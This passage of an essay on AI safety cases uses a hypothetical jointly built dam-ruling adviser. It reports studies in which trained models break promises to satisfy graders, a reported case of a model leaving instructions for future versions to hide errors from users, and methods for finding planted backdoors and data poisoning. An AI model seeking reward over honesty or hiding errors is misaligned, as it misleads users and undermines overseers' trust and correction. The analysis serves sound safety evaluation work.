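The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues also taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later checkpoints favored the grader's preferences more, though on some tests the evidence for an increase was mixed.

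This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking without a saboteur, but not that it always does. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The result may depend on how varied the training is. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because a trick that suits one kind of task helps only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help on every task. If real training works like this, inspectors could approve every task separately and still miss a trait that comes from the mixture.

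Accidental traits can also look like sabotage. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from the user. If the river commission found similar instructions in its own logs, Astria and Belmark would probably accuse each other of sabotage.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the adviser has a harmful trait nobody planted. Improving the data inspection would then reduce the total risk from about 10% to about 6%, and even a perfect search for saboteurs would leave that 5% risk.

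### What a safety case would claim

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers have begun to let outsiders test parts of such arguments. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research and three other organisations, whose assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the agreements, assessors can receive code, training data and checkpoints if their work requires it.

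Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage this, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Astria and Belmark's safety case would cover one set of weights, identified by its fingerprint, and one use, judging dam reports. It would claim that hidden favouritism is unlikely enough for that use, and support this with narrower claims:

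- The list of training inputs is complete, and those inputs produced these weights. If each state can reproduce the weights exactly on its own isolated machines, using only the listed files, this is strong evidence for both parts.
- Neither state could choose the random numbers.
- The code does what the states agreed and nothing else.
- The data contains no planted lesson that would change a ruling.
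- Training did not favour traits that the states don't want.
- If one of these claims is wrong, people will notice before the adviser does much harm.

The claim about the data would have the weakest support. The last claim depends on people continuing to review the rulings, and they may be tempted to stop once the inspectors find nothing. A backdoor the inspectors missed could then do more damage than one in a model that nobody trusted.

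For each claim, the states should estimate the chance that it is wrong and explain where the estimate comes from. They could replace some of the invented figures with measured ones by having a team plant backdoors in copies of the inputs for the inspectors to find. Banerjee and Aarne want governments to organise similar exercises, in which security companies try to poison frontier models. If the inspectors find all of 30 planted backdoors, their miss rate is probably below 10%, since inspectors who missed 10% would find all 30 only about 4% of the time. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 planted backdoors. The result would apply only to the kinds of backdoor that the team planted.

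### Who should have to prove it?

OpenAI's arrangement leaves much of the work of proof to the assessors. UA.News reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects the employees it may talk to. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that this structure makes it easy to hide things. Apollo may publish which questions it couldn't assess, which is a useful safeguard if readers treat those claims as unproven, but much less useful if they assume there are no problems because none were reported.

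Under the rule against black boxes, each state building a joint model would already have to justify whatever it contributes. Whoever wants to rely on the finished adviser should also have to justify relying on it. Otherwise Astria would have to find a backdoor before it could object, and it can't find a well-hidden one.

If the states demanded proof that no backdoor exists, either side could block the adviser forever, because nobody could provide that proof. They instead need to agree before training on how much risk they will accept, and compare it with the risk of leaving disputes to human judges, who may have hidden loyalties too. Shulman suggested to 80,000 Hours that AI could become more transparent than people are, and nobody can replay a judge's education from recorded inputs. A 5% chance of a hidden bias might be acceptable in an adviser whose rulings either state can appeal, but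 it would be far too high for an AI system that controls weapons.
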